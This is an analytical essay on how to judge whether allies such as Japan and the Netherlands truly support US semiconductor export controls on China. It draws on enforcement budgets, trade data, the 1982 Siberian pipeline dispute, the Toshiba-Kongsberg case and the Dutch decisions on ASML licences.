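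A government may be acting in good faith even if its export controls fail to stop sales. The United States wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military and largely failed. In 2015 the US Commerce Department blocked Intel from supplying processors to four Chinese organisations working on the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, which was used for nuclear weapons research, and Washington went on restricting sales to military customers. Yet a 2022 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most of the advanced chips the Chinese military bought were American designs.

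### Enforcement

Investigations are usually better evidence of a government's commitment than another entry on a control list, but it matters whom they protect. When South Korean police arrested former Samsung employees in September 2024 for selling secrets to a Chinese company, they were protecting Samsung. Charging a South Korean toolmaker over a sale it wanted to make would be much better evidence of support for export controls.

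Budgets are easier to compare than cases, but they need adjusting. BIS received $222.4 million in the 2024 fiscal year, almost twice what Germany planned to spend on its export control office, BAFA, in 2025. Allen and Goldston take this as a sign that allies invest too little. But the American economy is about six times the size of Germany's, so Germany may spend more relative to national income. BAFA's full name, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, also suggests that it spends some of its budget on other work.

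The American record shows that weak enforcement can coexist with strong political will. BIS's licensing workload has roughly doubled since 2012, while its budget for that work has barely grown after inflation. In November 2024 it fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for shipping wafers to a company on the Entity List, about 3 per cent of the shipments' value. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded a unit that prosecuted companies for export control violations. Judged by these facts alone, the United States might seem weakly committed to its own export controls.

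### What the scoring systems measure

Researchers have tried to combine such evidence into a single score. In an early attempt, the book *Nonproliferation Export Controls: A Global Evaluation*, the University of Georgia's Center for International Trade and Security assessed whether governments were carrying out their commitments on weapons of mass destruction. The center's researchers held long meetings with government officials and graded each country on 72 items, according to Gianaro (2001), in *A Watchful Eye*. More than half the countries failed, including China and nine former Soviet republics.

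The Center for International Trade and Security's *Strategic Trade* (2023) describes an online survey the centre ran in late 2021, in which trade control professionals answered questions about their own countries. Many had attended the centre's workshops. The respondents know details that no outsider could find, but they may have been assessing their own work.

The most detailed current system comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that specialises in nuclear proliferation. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, rank 200 countries and territories using 104 indicators. Of these, 88 earn points, nine deduct them, five offer extra credit and two are rounds of expert judgement. The indicators fall into five groups. The groups on enforcement and on preventing the financing of weapons proliferation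 carry the most weight. Legislation and the ability to monitor trade each count half as much, and international commitment a quarter as much. If the heaviest groups are worth *x* points each, the maximum of 1,300 points gives

x + x + x/2 + x/2 + x/4 = 3.25x = 1,300

so *x* is 400. A country can earn up to 400 points for enforcement and 400 for its financial controls, 200 each for legislation and monitoring, and 100 for commitment.

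| Country | Rank | Points out of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 1,075 |
| Singapore | 5 | 1,041 |
| Germany | 11 | 1,026 |
| Netherlands | 13 | 1,024 |
| Japan | 18 | 1,008 |
| South Korea | 19 | 1,004 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 882 |

These scores are almost useless for telling governments that support the chip controls from those that only acquiesce. Albright and colleagues gathered their data in 2022 and 2023, when Japan adopted controls on chipmaking equipment and South Korea did not, yet the two countries' scores are only four points apart. The Netherlands, which did adopt them, scored two points lower than Germany, which had not yet. Taiwan does not appear in the top 50, although it has equipment controls aimed specifically at China. Part of the reason may be that it does not officially belong to the international regimes.

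The index was built for a different purpose. It mainly concerns nuclear goods, and nearly a third of the points are for financial controls. Even its "commitment" score has little to do with will in the sense used here, because it counts membership of treaties and other international groups. Albright and colleagues say that it does not measure whether governments put those commitments into practice. An earlier paper, *Correlating Countries' Commitment to Non-Proliferation with their Level of Strategic Trade Control* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2022), compared commitment with trade control scores, which makes sense only if the two can differ. A high score is good evidence that a country could enforce a chip control if it wanted one, so "we lack the capacity" is a less convincing excuse from Singapore than from Malaysia.

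### Trade figures and company sales

China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up 72 per cent from $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. The *Financial Times* calculated these totals from Chinese customs data, and Allen and Goldston cite them as evidence that Chinese firms used the delay before the allied controls took effect to stockpile equipment. Japan's controls came into force in July 2023, and the Dutch controls followed later.

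Suppose that one of the imports was a Japanese etching tool. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The Chinese plant would have bought the tool in 2024 but ordered it early, which is stockpiling.
- The plant makes older kinds of chips and needed the tool to expand. No government had planned to restrict the sale.
- The plant could no longer get the American equivalent, so the sale was backfilling.

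The customs entry would be the same in each case, and more than one explanation may be true. Stockpiling would show that the Japanese government's timetable was slow, while an ordinary sale would show only where it had set the limits of its controls. Backfilling would be a sign of reluctance if officials knew about it and could have stopped it.

Later figures can help distinguish the three explanations. If buyers were stockpiling, orders should eventually fall. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less because they were still absorbing earlier purchases. Widespread backfilling should have hurt American toolmakers, but Allen found that revenue at the three largest, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figures are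 partly estimated). ASML and the Japanese firms Tokyo Electron and Advantest also grew faster in China. Backfilling is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the overall rise, though it could still be common for particular advanced tools. Allen thinks stockpiling is the most likely cause, and he adds that China also bought more of the still-legal equipment for making older kinds of chips.

China's share of a company's sales is an even less reliable guide to its government's policy. About half of Japan's chipmaking equipment sales went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. ASML earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China in 2025 and about 16 per cent in the United States, according to Benson and Linafelter. Suppose ASML keeps selling China 27 machines a year while demand for AI chips raises its sales elsewhere from 73 to 108. China's share would drop from 27 to 20 per cent without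 any change in Dutch policy.

Chinese competition could reduce the share too. Chinese toolmakers increased their share of their home market from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors*. They did best in etching and thin-film deposition, where their share is now 40 per cent. A fall in Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales could therefore mean that Japan had tightened its controls, or that customers had switched to a Chinese firm such as Naura.

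### Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea

Trade figures can also make a determined government look half-hearted. In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers need. Exporters could no longer cover many shipments with one bulk licence and had to apply separately for each contract. Tokyo accused Seoul of failing to prevent the resale of strategic goods, while press reports linked the decision to a dispute over wartime labour, but in either case Japan acted for its own reasons.

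*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) estimates the effects of export controls mainly through difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in the affected trade with the change in similar trade that the controls did not touch, to remove the effect of general market swings.

| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Effect on Japanese exports to South Korea |
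|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | Fell by 87.9% |
| Photoresist | 88% | No large fall |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | No large fall |

Japan's rule would have looked close to an embargo to someone who checked only hydrogen fluoride, but might have seemed to be for show to someone who checked only photoresist, where South Korea depended most on Japan. The difference may be partly because Japan's trade ministry allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales in December 2019, as Makioka and Zhang note in a shorter account of the study.

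Companies also found ways around the rule. Japanese companies made more of the three chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which needed no Japanese export licence because the chemicals were not shipped from Japan. South Korean firms also made more, with help from a government programme worth about $6 billion over seven years. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose by 94.6 per cent, and some of that hydrogen fluoride may have been sent on to South Korea.

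Allen and Goldston cite this research as proof that Japanese firms "simply relocated production", but that claim is stronger than the evidence allows. Makioka and Zhang say the rise in local production is consistent with relocation, but that they would need more detailed data on individual firms to establish the mechanism. The case is still a good reason not to infer a government's will from the effect of its rules. Japan acted without American prompting, yet its firms could still legally supply South Korean customers from factories in South Korea.

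American toolmakers have made similar moves. In 2016 the three largest sold about $1.10 worth of equipment to China for every $1 worth exported there from the United States. Allen estimates that the figure had reached $3.10 by 2024. Industry sources told him that firms originally made much of this shift to legally avoid controls that applied only to exports from the United States. KLA and Applied Materials have been expanding in Singapore, and Lam's largest factory is in Malaysia. If Malaysian exports of chipmaking equipment to China rise, the seller may well be an American company, and the increase may not reflect the Malaysian government's attitude at all.

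### When American pressure changes

Changes in American pressure come closest to testing what an ally would do without it, but tightening rules when pressure rises is weak evidence of commitment. In December 2024 BIS exempted Dutch and Japanese equipment from its wider foreign direct product rule, and within seven weeks both governments announced further controls. The Dutch trade minister cited increased security risks, as a supporter would, but a government that was only acquiescing might have announced the same controls to keep the exemption.

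South Korea, by contrast, had not adopted controls equivalent to those of the United States by March 2025, even though Washington had offered it a possible exemption for doing so. Seoul may have opposed the restrictions or found it convenient to let BIS impose them.

A fall in American pressure would show more about an ally's commitment, but there has been no clear example of one. Washington relaxed its policy on some AI chips in January 2026 but kept its controls on chipmaking equipment, so allies that kept restricting equipment were still following American policy. Benson and Linafelter report that BIS has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments and restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings. That probably weakened the routine pressure on allies, but Congress was threatening them with the MATCH Act at the same time. A government that expects the pressure to return has a reason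 to keep its controls even if it dislikes them.

Repealing a rule also takes effort and would annoy Washington, so a reluctant government might leave its controls in place and neglect them. The fact that a law remains in force is then less informative than whether officials add new machines to the control list, refuse export applications and inspect exporters when nobody in Washington is asking them to. Toolmakers regularly bring out new models, so a list that nobody updates will gradually stop covering the most important equipment.

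## The 1982 pipeline dispute and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sales

Outsiders rarely learn what allied governments tell Washington in private about the chip controls. They know much more about such exchanges during the Cold War, because governments have since opened many of their files. In 1982 Britain, France, Italy and West Germany openly rejected an American ban on equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline, although the British government privately shared many of Washington's aims. In 1987 a newspaper revealed that companies in Japan and Norway, both members of the Western export control system, had sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

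### How CoCom worked

That system was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. Its members, mainly NATO countries and Japan, agreed on goods to keep from the Soviet Union and other communist states. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement without a treaty. Members kept three lists, covering nuclear goods, weapons, and industrial goods with military uses. If a company wanted to sell the Soviet Union one of the more sensitive items, its government had to ask CoCom for an exception, which any member could veto.

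Each government enforced CoCom's rules with its own customs officers and police. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and could not punish a member that ignored the rules. It also kept its lists and procedures secret, partly to protect member governments from opposition at home, so even governments that took the controls seriously normally said nothing about them in public.

In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. Washington first refused because the presses might help Soviet aircraft makers, then relented because a French company was selling similar ones. CoCom blocked the American sale anyway. France had never asked CoCom about its own exports and did not admit to them, so officially there was no French competitor. Wrubel says Washington overlooked such evasions until the Toshiba case because it feared pressure would break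 up CoCom.

Allies' early cooperation is not clear evidence of support, because the Battle Act of 1951 denied US aid to countries that allowed strategic exports to the communist bloc. CoCom ceased to function in March 1994, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, and the Wassenaar Arrangement later replaced it.

### A ban on equipment for a Siberian pipeline

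By the end of 1981, West European companies had contracts to supply turbines and compressors for a pipeline from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia. Much of this equipment depended on American technology, especially General Electric's rotors. The Reagan administration opposed the project because it would earn Moscow hard currency and make Europe more dependent on Soviet gas. *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* (Nephew 2019) cites estimates that Soviet gas would meet about 30 per cent of gas demand in West Germany, France, Italy and Spain, but only 5 to 6 per cent of Western Europe's total energy needs.

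On 13 December 1981 Poland's government imposed martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan blamed Moscow, and at the end of the month he banned American exports of pipeline equipment. European governments were less sure of the Soviet role, but in January the European Community's foreign ministers promised not to undermine the American sanctions, as Perlow recounts in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (1983). The promise did not settle whether companies could fulfil contracts they had already signed.

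On 18 June 1982 Reagan closed that gap by extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The extension applied even to contracts signed before the original ban. It covered goods made abroad from American technical data, much as the foreign direct product rule does today.

Washington argued that the licensees had accepted such limits in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), licences for American technology had required foreign companies to follow American rules on resale since the early 1950s. Dresser Industries, a Texas company whose French subsidiary was making compressors for the pipeline, replied that its subsidiary had never agreed to controls that Washington might impose later. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984) describes the resulting court case, in which Dresser failed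 to get an injunction.

### How four governments refused

Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. On 30 June the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, made an order naming the American regulations as damaging to British trade. On 2 August he forbade four companies to comply with the embargo. He told the House of Lords that the American claim was "repugnant in international law" (Hansard, 1982), and gave the threat to British jobs as another major reason for acting.

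The French prime minister's office announced on 22 July that companies must honour their pipeline contracts. On 23 August the French government requisitioned the services of Dresser's French subsidiary, ordering it to finish and deliver its compressors. French police supervised the loading of the first three. The American government later accused the subsidiary of bad faith, alleging that it had encouraged the French government to issue the order.

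| Country | What the government did | What companies shipped | American penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Requisitioned the services of Dresser-France | Three compressors | Dresser-France and Creusot-Loire, 26 August |
| Italy | Made a formal announcement in July backing the contracts | Two turbines | Nuovo Pignone, 4 September |
| Britain | Forbade four companies to comply with the ban | Six turbines | John Brown Engineering, 9 September |
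| West Germany | Objected, and said that the pipeline would be built | Two turbines | AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann, 5 October |

Nephew quotes the political scientist Lisa Martin as saying that European governments "followed one another in formally ordering their firms" to ignore the ban. That seems too strong for West Germany. Perlow mentions an objection from Bonn but no order, and German companies shipped their turbines anyway.

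The American penalties, called temporary denial orders, cut companies off from American exports. The first two covered all American goods and technology, but within two weeks Washington limited the orders to oil and gas equipment, partly because officials feared that a broader ban would severely damage John Brown and embarrass the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Even so, the US Commerce Secretary estimated that four of the European companies would each lose between $75 million and $600 million in sales over three years. American companies stood to lose about $600 million.

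### What the governments said in private

Thatcher had objected to the sanctions privately before Britain took public action. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Prime Ministerial Private Office files* (2012) lists a conversation with Reagan on 23 June and a message to him two days later, both about the sanctions. Nephew suggests that American officials may have thought resistance was collapsing because European governments took no concrete action in June and July. European companies had indeed begun to comply, but Britain had already taken its first legal step, and the governments probably still hoped to settle the matter quietly.

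On 30 July Thatcher wrote to Reagan again, saying that Britain would take only "the absolute minimum action" to protect existing contracts (Cabinet Office, *Message from the Prime Minister to President Reagan*, 1982). She saw little difference between the two governments on the broader issues, agreed with him about Poland, and wanted a common Western strategy for trade with the East. Three days later her government ordered British companies to disobey him. She supported much of his aim but rejected his method. Other allies shared less of the aim, since some hoped that trade would improve relations with Moscow.

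On 13 November Reagan lifted both the original ban and the June extension. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he announced that the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to work to harmonise export credit. He said the sanctions were no longer necessary with these measures in place. Three hours later the French foreign ministry declared that France was "not a party" to the agreement. British and French ministers maintained that Washington had simply backed down.

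Minutes of the National Security Council (1982) from four days earlier undermine both versions. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, told Reagan that the allies had been careful not to discuss the pipeline ban during the talks, but that their final approval depended on what he did about it. So the two were linked, contrary to what Paris claimed. Yet the allies had conceded little. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, said that apart from the pause in gas contracts the text was "basically an agreement to consider an agreement". Shultz acknowledged that the promised improvements to CoCom were already under way. He also wanted to lift the ban before the Soviets finished the pipeline, because keeping it would then look like failure.

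Private documents can mislead too. On 2 July 1982, Reagan wrote to Thatcher that he would lift the sanctions once Poland was moving towards greater freedom (*Reagan letter to Thatcher*, 1982). By November Weinberger thought the situation there was getting worse, and Reagan lifted them anyway. On 12 November he told Thatcher in another letter (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1982) that this was a "separate decision" from the trade agreement, which let the allies deny that they had made a bargain. But in a secret directive later that month, he told his officials that he had cancelled the sanctions "on the expectation of firm allied commitments" (White House, *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions*, 1982).

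### Milling machines for submarine propellers

In 1980 the Soviet trading organisation Tekmashimport was looking for machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. A small Japanese trading company put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. The parties signed five contracts in 1981. Toshiba Machine would supply four milling machines, each two storeys high, for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*. Kongsberg Trade, part of a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, would supply the computers to control them.

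CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so both companies gave false information about the equipment and its use to get export licences. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) licensed the equipment believing it was a simpler model for a civilian plant in Leningrad, and none of its inspectors questioned the application. In 1984 Toshiba Machine exported four more propeller-making machines.

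Accounts of how the sales were discovered differ. Japanese officials said that an employee of the trading company threatened in December 1985 to reveal the sales unless he was paid, and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid him. Pentagon officials said that they had pieced the story together from clues. The public learned of the sales from a Detroit newspaper on 27 April 1987.

Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year. Police arrested two employees, and the heads of Toshiba Machine and its parent company resigned. The government raised the maximum prison sentence for breaking CoCom rules from three years to five, and the maximum ban on an offending exporter from one year to three. MITI planned to increase the number of its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, brought criminal charges against its manager and proposed a stricter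 law.

It is hard to tell from Japan's reforms whether it supported the controls, because a government angry at being deceived would have made the same reforms as one afraid for Toshiba's American sales, which were more than $2 billion a year. Members of Congress had smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate wanted to ban the company's products for two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions, but Congress included a version of them in the 1988 trade act.

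MITI's earlier conduct is better evidence. Some years before, a Japanese company was selling a floating dock to the Soviet Union. Japan's Defence Agency warned that the dock could have military uses, but MITI did not revoke the licence. In 1987 Japanese newspapers reported that a MITI official had advised Toshiba Machine on ways around CoCom's rules. If those reports were right, a shortage of inspectors was only part of the problem.

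The Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian investigators found French, British, Italian and West German companies had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Much of this equipment ended up at military sites. Judged only by public quarrels with Washington, Japan would have seemed much more cooperative than Britain in 1982. The investigation suggests that neither country's enforcement was reliable, even for goods that everyone agreed were dangerous.

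### Why allies cooperated

Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, *Economic Containment* (1992), distinguishes a strategic embargo, which withholds goods of military value, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken an opponent's whole economy. Allies were generally willing to join a strategic embargo but resisted economic warfare. Mastanduno also argues that cooperation depended on American leadership, including the example Washington set in controlling its own exports.

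This fits the pipeline dispute well. The turbines would have pumped gas, and the Americans who wanted to stop them were mainly trying to deprive Moscow of money. The milling machines were plainly strategic, so the allies agreed to restrict them, but agreeing on a list of restricted goods did not ensure that the restrictions were enforced.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the basis for much of Nephew's history, Martin asks how a country that wants sanctions gets others to join. She separates cases where governments want the same sanctions anyway from cases where the leading country has to threaten or reward the others. This is close to the distinction between support and acquiescence. Martin found more cooperation when the leading country accepted serious costs itself and when it worked through an international institution, because both made its commitment more credible.

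In June 1982 Reagan acted outside CoCom and refused to stop American grain exports to the Soviet Union, having campaigned against an earlier grain embargo. Cockfield complained in the House of Lords that this was inequitable. Japan had a similar grievance. In 1981 Reagan asked Tokyo to stop Komatsu from selling pipelayers to the Soviet Union. Ten days after the prime minister agreed, the US Commerce Department licensed Caterpillar, Komatsu's American rival, to sell pipelayers there. Martin's theory is less helpful on Toshiba, because it is better at explaining why governments join sanctions than how strictly they enforce them.

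### How far the comparison with China holds

Washington has again asked allies to give up sales while it permits some American ones, such as sales of the H200. Mastanduno's distinction also applies here, because allies can see limits meant to preserve the American lead in AI as economic warfare.

A Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment clearly has more to lose from export controls than most European exporters did in 1982. China has recently bought about half of Japan's chipmaking equipment, while trade with the Soviet bloc made up about 2 to 6 per cent of the total trade of the larger West European countries, and the pipeline was a single project. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of one industry's sales and the second is a share of national trade. Many allies also feel less threatened by China than they did by the Soviet army, although Japan and Taiwan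 have more reason to worry than the Netherlands.

Restrictions may also lead the target country to make the restricted goods itself. In the early 1960s, under American pressure, West Germany cancelled contracts to sell the Soviet Union wide-diameter pipe. George Ball, a senior American diplomat at the time, later recalled the Soviet ambassador thanking him because the embargo had forced the Soviet Union to build its own pipe mills. European governments used a similar argument against the 1982 ban, and Chinese toolmakers' recent gains in their home market make it plausible again. An ally that makes this argument may be right and may also want to protect its sales.

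The biggest difference today is that the United States has more power over foreign companies. Toshiba's machines involved no American goods or technology, so American export law did not cover them, and Washington had to rely on Tokyo to enforce the rules. The foreign direct product rule now lets BIS claim jurisdiction over many foreign machines. European companies could defy the 1982 ban partly because General Electric had already delivered some of the rotors. A toolmaker that needs new American parts every month is in a weaker position. That would limit any European countermeasure to the MATCH Act, because a government can order a company to ignore American law but can't make an American supplier ship the parts.

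## The Netherlands and Germany, 2019 to 2025

A Dutch newspaper obtained the defence ministry's 2020 advice on ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, in less than three years, whereas Britain kept its papers on the pipeline dispute closed for about thirty. The ministry wanted to keep ASML's best machines out of China to protect Dutch and NATO security, and it added that the United States had also asked for this. In public, Dutch ministers have mostly cited security and left out the American request. When researchers asked German officials about Germany's own controls, the officials cited American requests and left out security.

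### The EUV licence and the memo of October 2020

ASML's EUV machines, which cost about $200 million each, needed an export licence long before the American controls of 2022. The company's licence to send one to a Chinese customer expired, and from June 2019 it waited for a new licence. In January 2020 Reuters reported that the US government had pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale. NL Times (2020) summarised that report and added a statement from ASML that it was still waiting. By not issuing the licence, the Dutch government avoided having to explain a refusal.

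The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, was less discreet. "We have made it very clear to the Dutch," he said, according to DutchNews.nl (2020), citing the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. The Chinese ambassador warned that giving in to the Americans would harm relations with Beijing. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, said that "our country makes its own wise decisions", according to the trade magazine Bits&Chips, but he would have had good reason to say this even if he had given in.

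Washington used arguments as well as pressure. In their CSIS study, Allen and Goldston mention reports that the first Trump administration showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence on the dangers of China acquiring ASML's technology. If the intelligence convinced them, they had their own reason to keep withholding the licence, even if the Americans lost interest. The Hague had let advanced chipmaking equipment go to China for most of the 2010s, so American efforts probably caused the change in policy, but it is less clear whether the Dutch were persuaded or gave in to pressure.

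The Dutch defence ministry's October 2020 advice to the foreign ministry is the best evidence of persuasion. Het Financieele Dagblad published a slightly redacted copy in January 2023 after a freedom of information request (Euronews, 2023). The defence ministry opposed any licence for EUV exports to China. It argued that such exports would make it much more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against weapons built without Western help. It added that the United States, "our most important strategic security partner", had urgently appealed to the Netherlands not to export the technology.

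The officials were writing for colleagues, so they had less reason than Rutte to tailor their words to Washington or Beijing. But they wrote sixteen months after ASML began waiting, and may have been justifying a policy the cabinet had already chosen. The two reasons they gave are also hard to separate, because a small country that relies on the United States for its defence may count American goodwill as a security interest. The memo is good evidence that one ministry had a further reason, but it is unknown whether that reason would have been enough for the whole cabinet.

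CSIS also partly credits the memo for the wider Dutch controls of March 2023. That link looks weak because the ministry was writing about EUV machines, which ASML already could not ship to China, while the 2023 controls covered DUV machines and came more than two years later.

### The understanding of January 2023

The American rules of October 2022 gave Dutch toolmakers a new incentive to develop tools for markets that American firms dominated. Before then, doing so would have cost them billions for a small share of those markets. With the Americans shut out of advanced Chinese plants, the investment might have paid off. Allen and Benson (2023), in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

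In late January 2023, the Netherlands reached an undisclosed agreement with the United States and Japan. Some officials told Allen and Benson that it was more an "understanding" than a formal deal, because the governments still had details to work out. Allen and Benson think the Biden administration kept quiet about it to respect its allies' wish for secrecy.

They also point out that some Dutch changes might never become public. The Dutch government could move from judging license applications case by case to presuming denial without changing a published regulation.

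The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the first new controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. They covered the most advanced DUV immersion machines, which print finer circuits by shining light through a film of water. She did not mention the United States, Japan or China. According to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, she gave three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to prevent unwanted long-term dependence on other countries, and to maintain Dutch technological leadership.

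The Netherlands would still have an interest in the last aim if Washington changed its policy, but export controls do not clearly serve that aim. Withholding machines might slow Chinese competitors, but it might also encourage them, and ASML would lose revenue that it could spend on research.

DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that ASML did not expect a significant effect on its financial outlook, because the measure covered only the most advanced tools. If ASML was right, the Dutch government was not yet giving up much, so its agreement was weak evidence of support. China still objected, and its ambassador told a Dutch newspaper that his country "won't just swallow this".

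The Dutch government published the detailed order on 30 June, and the licence requirement took effect on 1 September. In the government's announcement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher said, "We've taken this step on national security grounds."

### Why the EU leaves the decision to its members

Schreinemacher used a national power because the European Union could not have imposed the control. The EU's dual-use regulation obliges member states to require licences for the goods listed in its Annex I. But the EU compiles that list from what governments agree in the international export control regimes, and Russia can block additions at Wassenaar. According to CSIS, the European Commission admits that it lacks the legal powers to adopt uniform controls across the EU. In late 2025 the Commission added to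 the list some chipmaking equipment that Russia had blocked, but only after member states had agreed among themselves to control it.

Sanctions, the EU's other option, need a unanimous vote in the Council, so one government with a lot of trade to lose could stop them. The EU also has no licensing officers or prosecutors for export controls, so national authorities decide every application and investigate every breach.

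Article 9 of the regulation fills part of the gap by letting a member state ban the export of an unlisted item, or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. The government must notify the Commission, which publishes the national lists. Under Article 10, another member state can then require a licence for an item on the Dutch list if it warns the exporter that the item may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

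Suppose a German company makes an inspection tool that is on the Dutch list but not the German one. The German authorities could use Article 10 to stop a worrying sale to China, but they would have to notice it first. If they did nothing, the company could legally ship a tool that a Dutch competitor would need permission to sell.

Article 9 required the Dutch to notify Brussels, so the notification is not evidence that they wanted EU-wide controls. CSIS interprets it as a sign that they did, and they may well have. Spain, France, Germany and Italy also adopted national controls in the two years before March 2025, which is better evidence that the Dutch were not alone.

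The legal basis may also explain some of the Dutch emphasis on security. If a minister had said she was restricting exports to please Washington or to protect ASML's market position, a company could have used that statement to argue in court that the measure fell outside Article 9. Ministers would therefore have had reason to cite security whatever their motives.

### Country-neutral rules and what ministers said about China

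In April 2023 Schreinemacher called Dutch export policy "country-neutral", but said that officials consider each export's buyer, intended use and destination. Her successor, Geoffrey van Leeuwen, was more direct, telling parliament in written answers in February 2024 that China was seeking foreign expertise, including Dutch lithography expertise, to make its military technology self-sufficient. The Japan Times (2024) reported that such fears were behind recent decisions to refuse ASML licences.

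Naming China is modest evidence of support, because it risked a quarrel that the country-neutral wording was meant to avoid. It also fits other Dutch policy. In April 2023 the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, called China the greatest threat to the Netherlands' economic security. In the following two months the government began screening investments in its chip industry and considered vetting foreign doctoral students in technical subjects, though no American export rule required either step.

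Van Leeuwen was less open about the Americans' role. ASML had confirmed on New Year's Day that the government had revoked one of its export licences. Toby Sterling of Reuters reported that Zeedijk, a member of parliament, asked whether Washington had requested this and got no answer. Zeedijk accepted there might be real security issues but said people also suspected economic reasons.

### Two machines that changed hands

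By then Washington had imposed its own export controls on two older ASML immersion machines, the 1970i and the 1980i, that the Dutch rules did not cover. Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC had learned to make advanced chips with mid-range DUV equipment by exposing the same wafer several times, a technique called multipatterning. This made the two machines more important than their place in ASML's product range suggested.

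In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over both machines because they contained American parts. Normally, a foreign machine falls under American rules only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent. BIS removed that threshold for these machines when the buyer was an advanced chip plant, so any American part was enough. But it exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself.

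Dutch MPs asked what this meant for national sovereignty, and ASML struggled with two licensing systems, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. On 6 September 2024 Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, announced that both machines would need Dutch licences from the following day. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) cited the American exception and said the company would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington. ASML called this a technical change.

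| Equipment | Who required the licence |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Netherlands, throughout the period |
| NXT:2000i and later DUV immersion machines | The Netherlands, from 1 September 2023 |
| 1970i and 1980i DUV immersion machines | The United States, from October 2023, for advanced plants; the Netherlands, from 7 September 2024 |
| Certain measuring and inspection equipment | The Netherlands, from 1 April 2025 |

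With this change, the Dutch government both aligned its rules with American ones and recovered authority over exports. It adopted American wording for the passages on lithography one day after BIS had updated its own rules, but it could now in principle approve a sale that BIS would have refused. Klever mentioned only security, saying in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that technological advances had increased the risks of exporting this equipment. Multipatterning makes that reason plausible, but it was equally plausible in October 2023, when the government left the machines off its list.

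From then on, the American exception made the Dutch rule a poor test of the government's commitment to export controls. If The Hague repealed its licence requirement, the exception would lapse and ASML would have to apply to Washington for licences again. So even a government that thought the restriction pointless would have a good reason to keep it.

Licensing decisions would be more informative. The Dutch requirement is wider than the American one on paper, because it applies to every destination outside the EU, but Dutch officials judge each application separately and could be more lenient. Outsiders have little chance of learning whether they are, because since September 2023 the government has left most of ASML's sales to China out of its published figures on dual-use exports, as the foreign ministry confirmed to Reuters.

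### Disagreement in the cabinet and at ASML

Klever said that the September decision was purely about national security and that the Americans had not prompted it: "We decide that ourselves." Dirk Beljaarts, the economics minister and a fellow member of the right-wing PVV, suspected that "other interests" were involved and suggested that Washington might be acting partly out of economic self-interest. According to NL Times' *Disagreements among PVV ministers over ASML export restrictions*, he acknowledged that the measures were based on safety but added, "It may not be my way."

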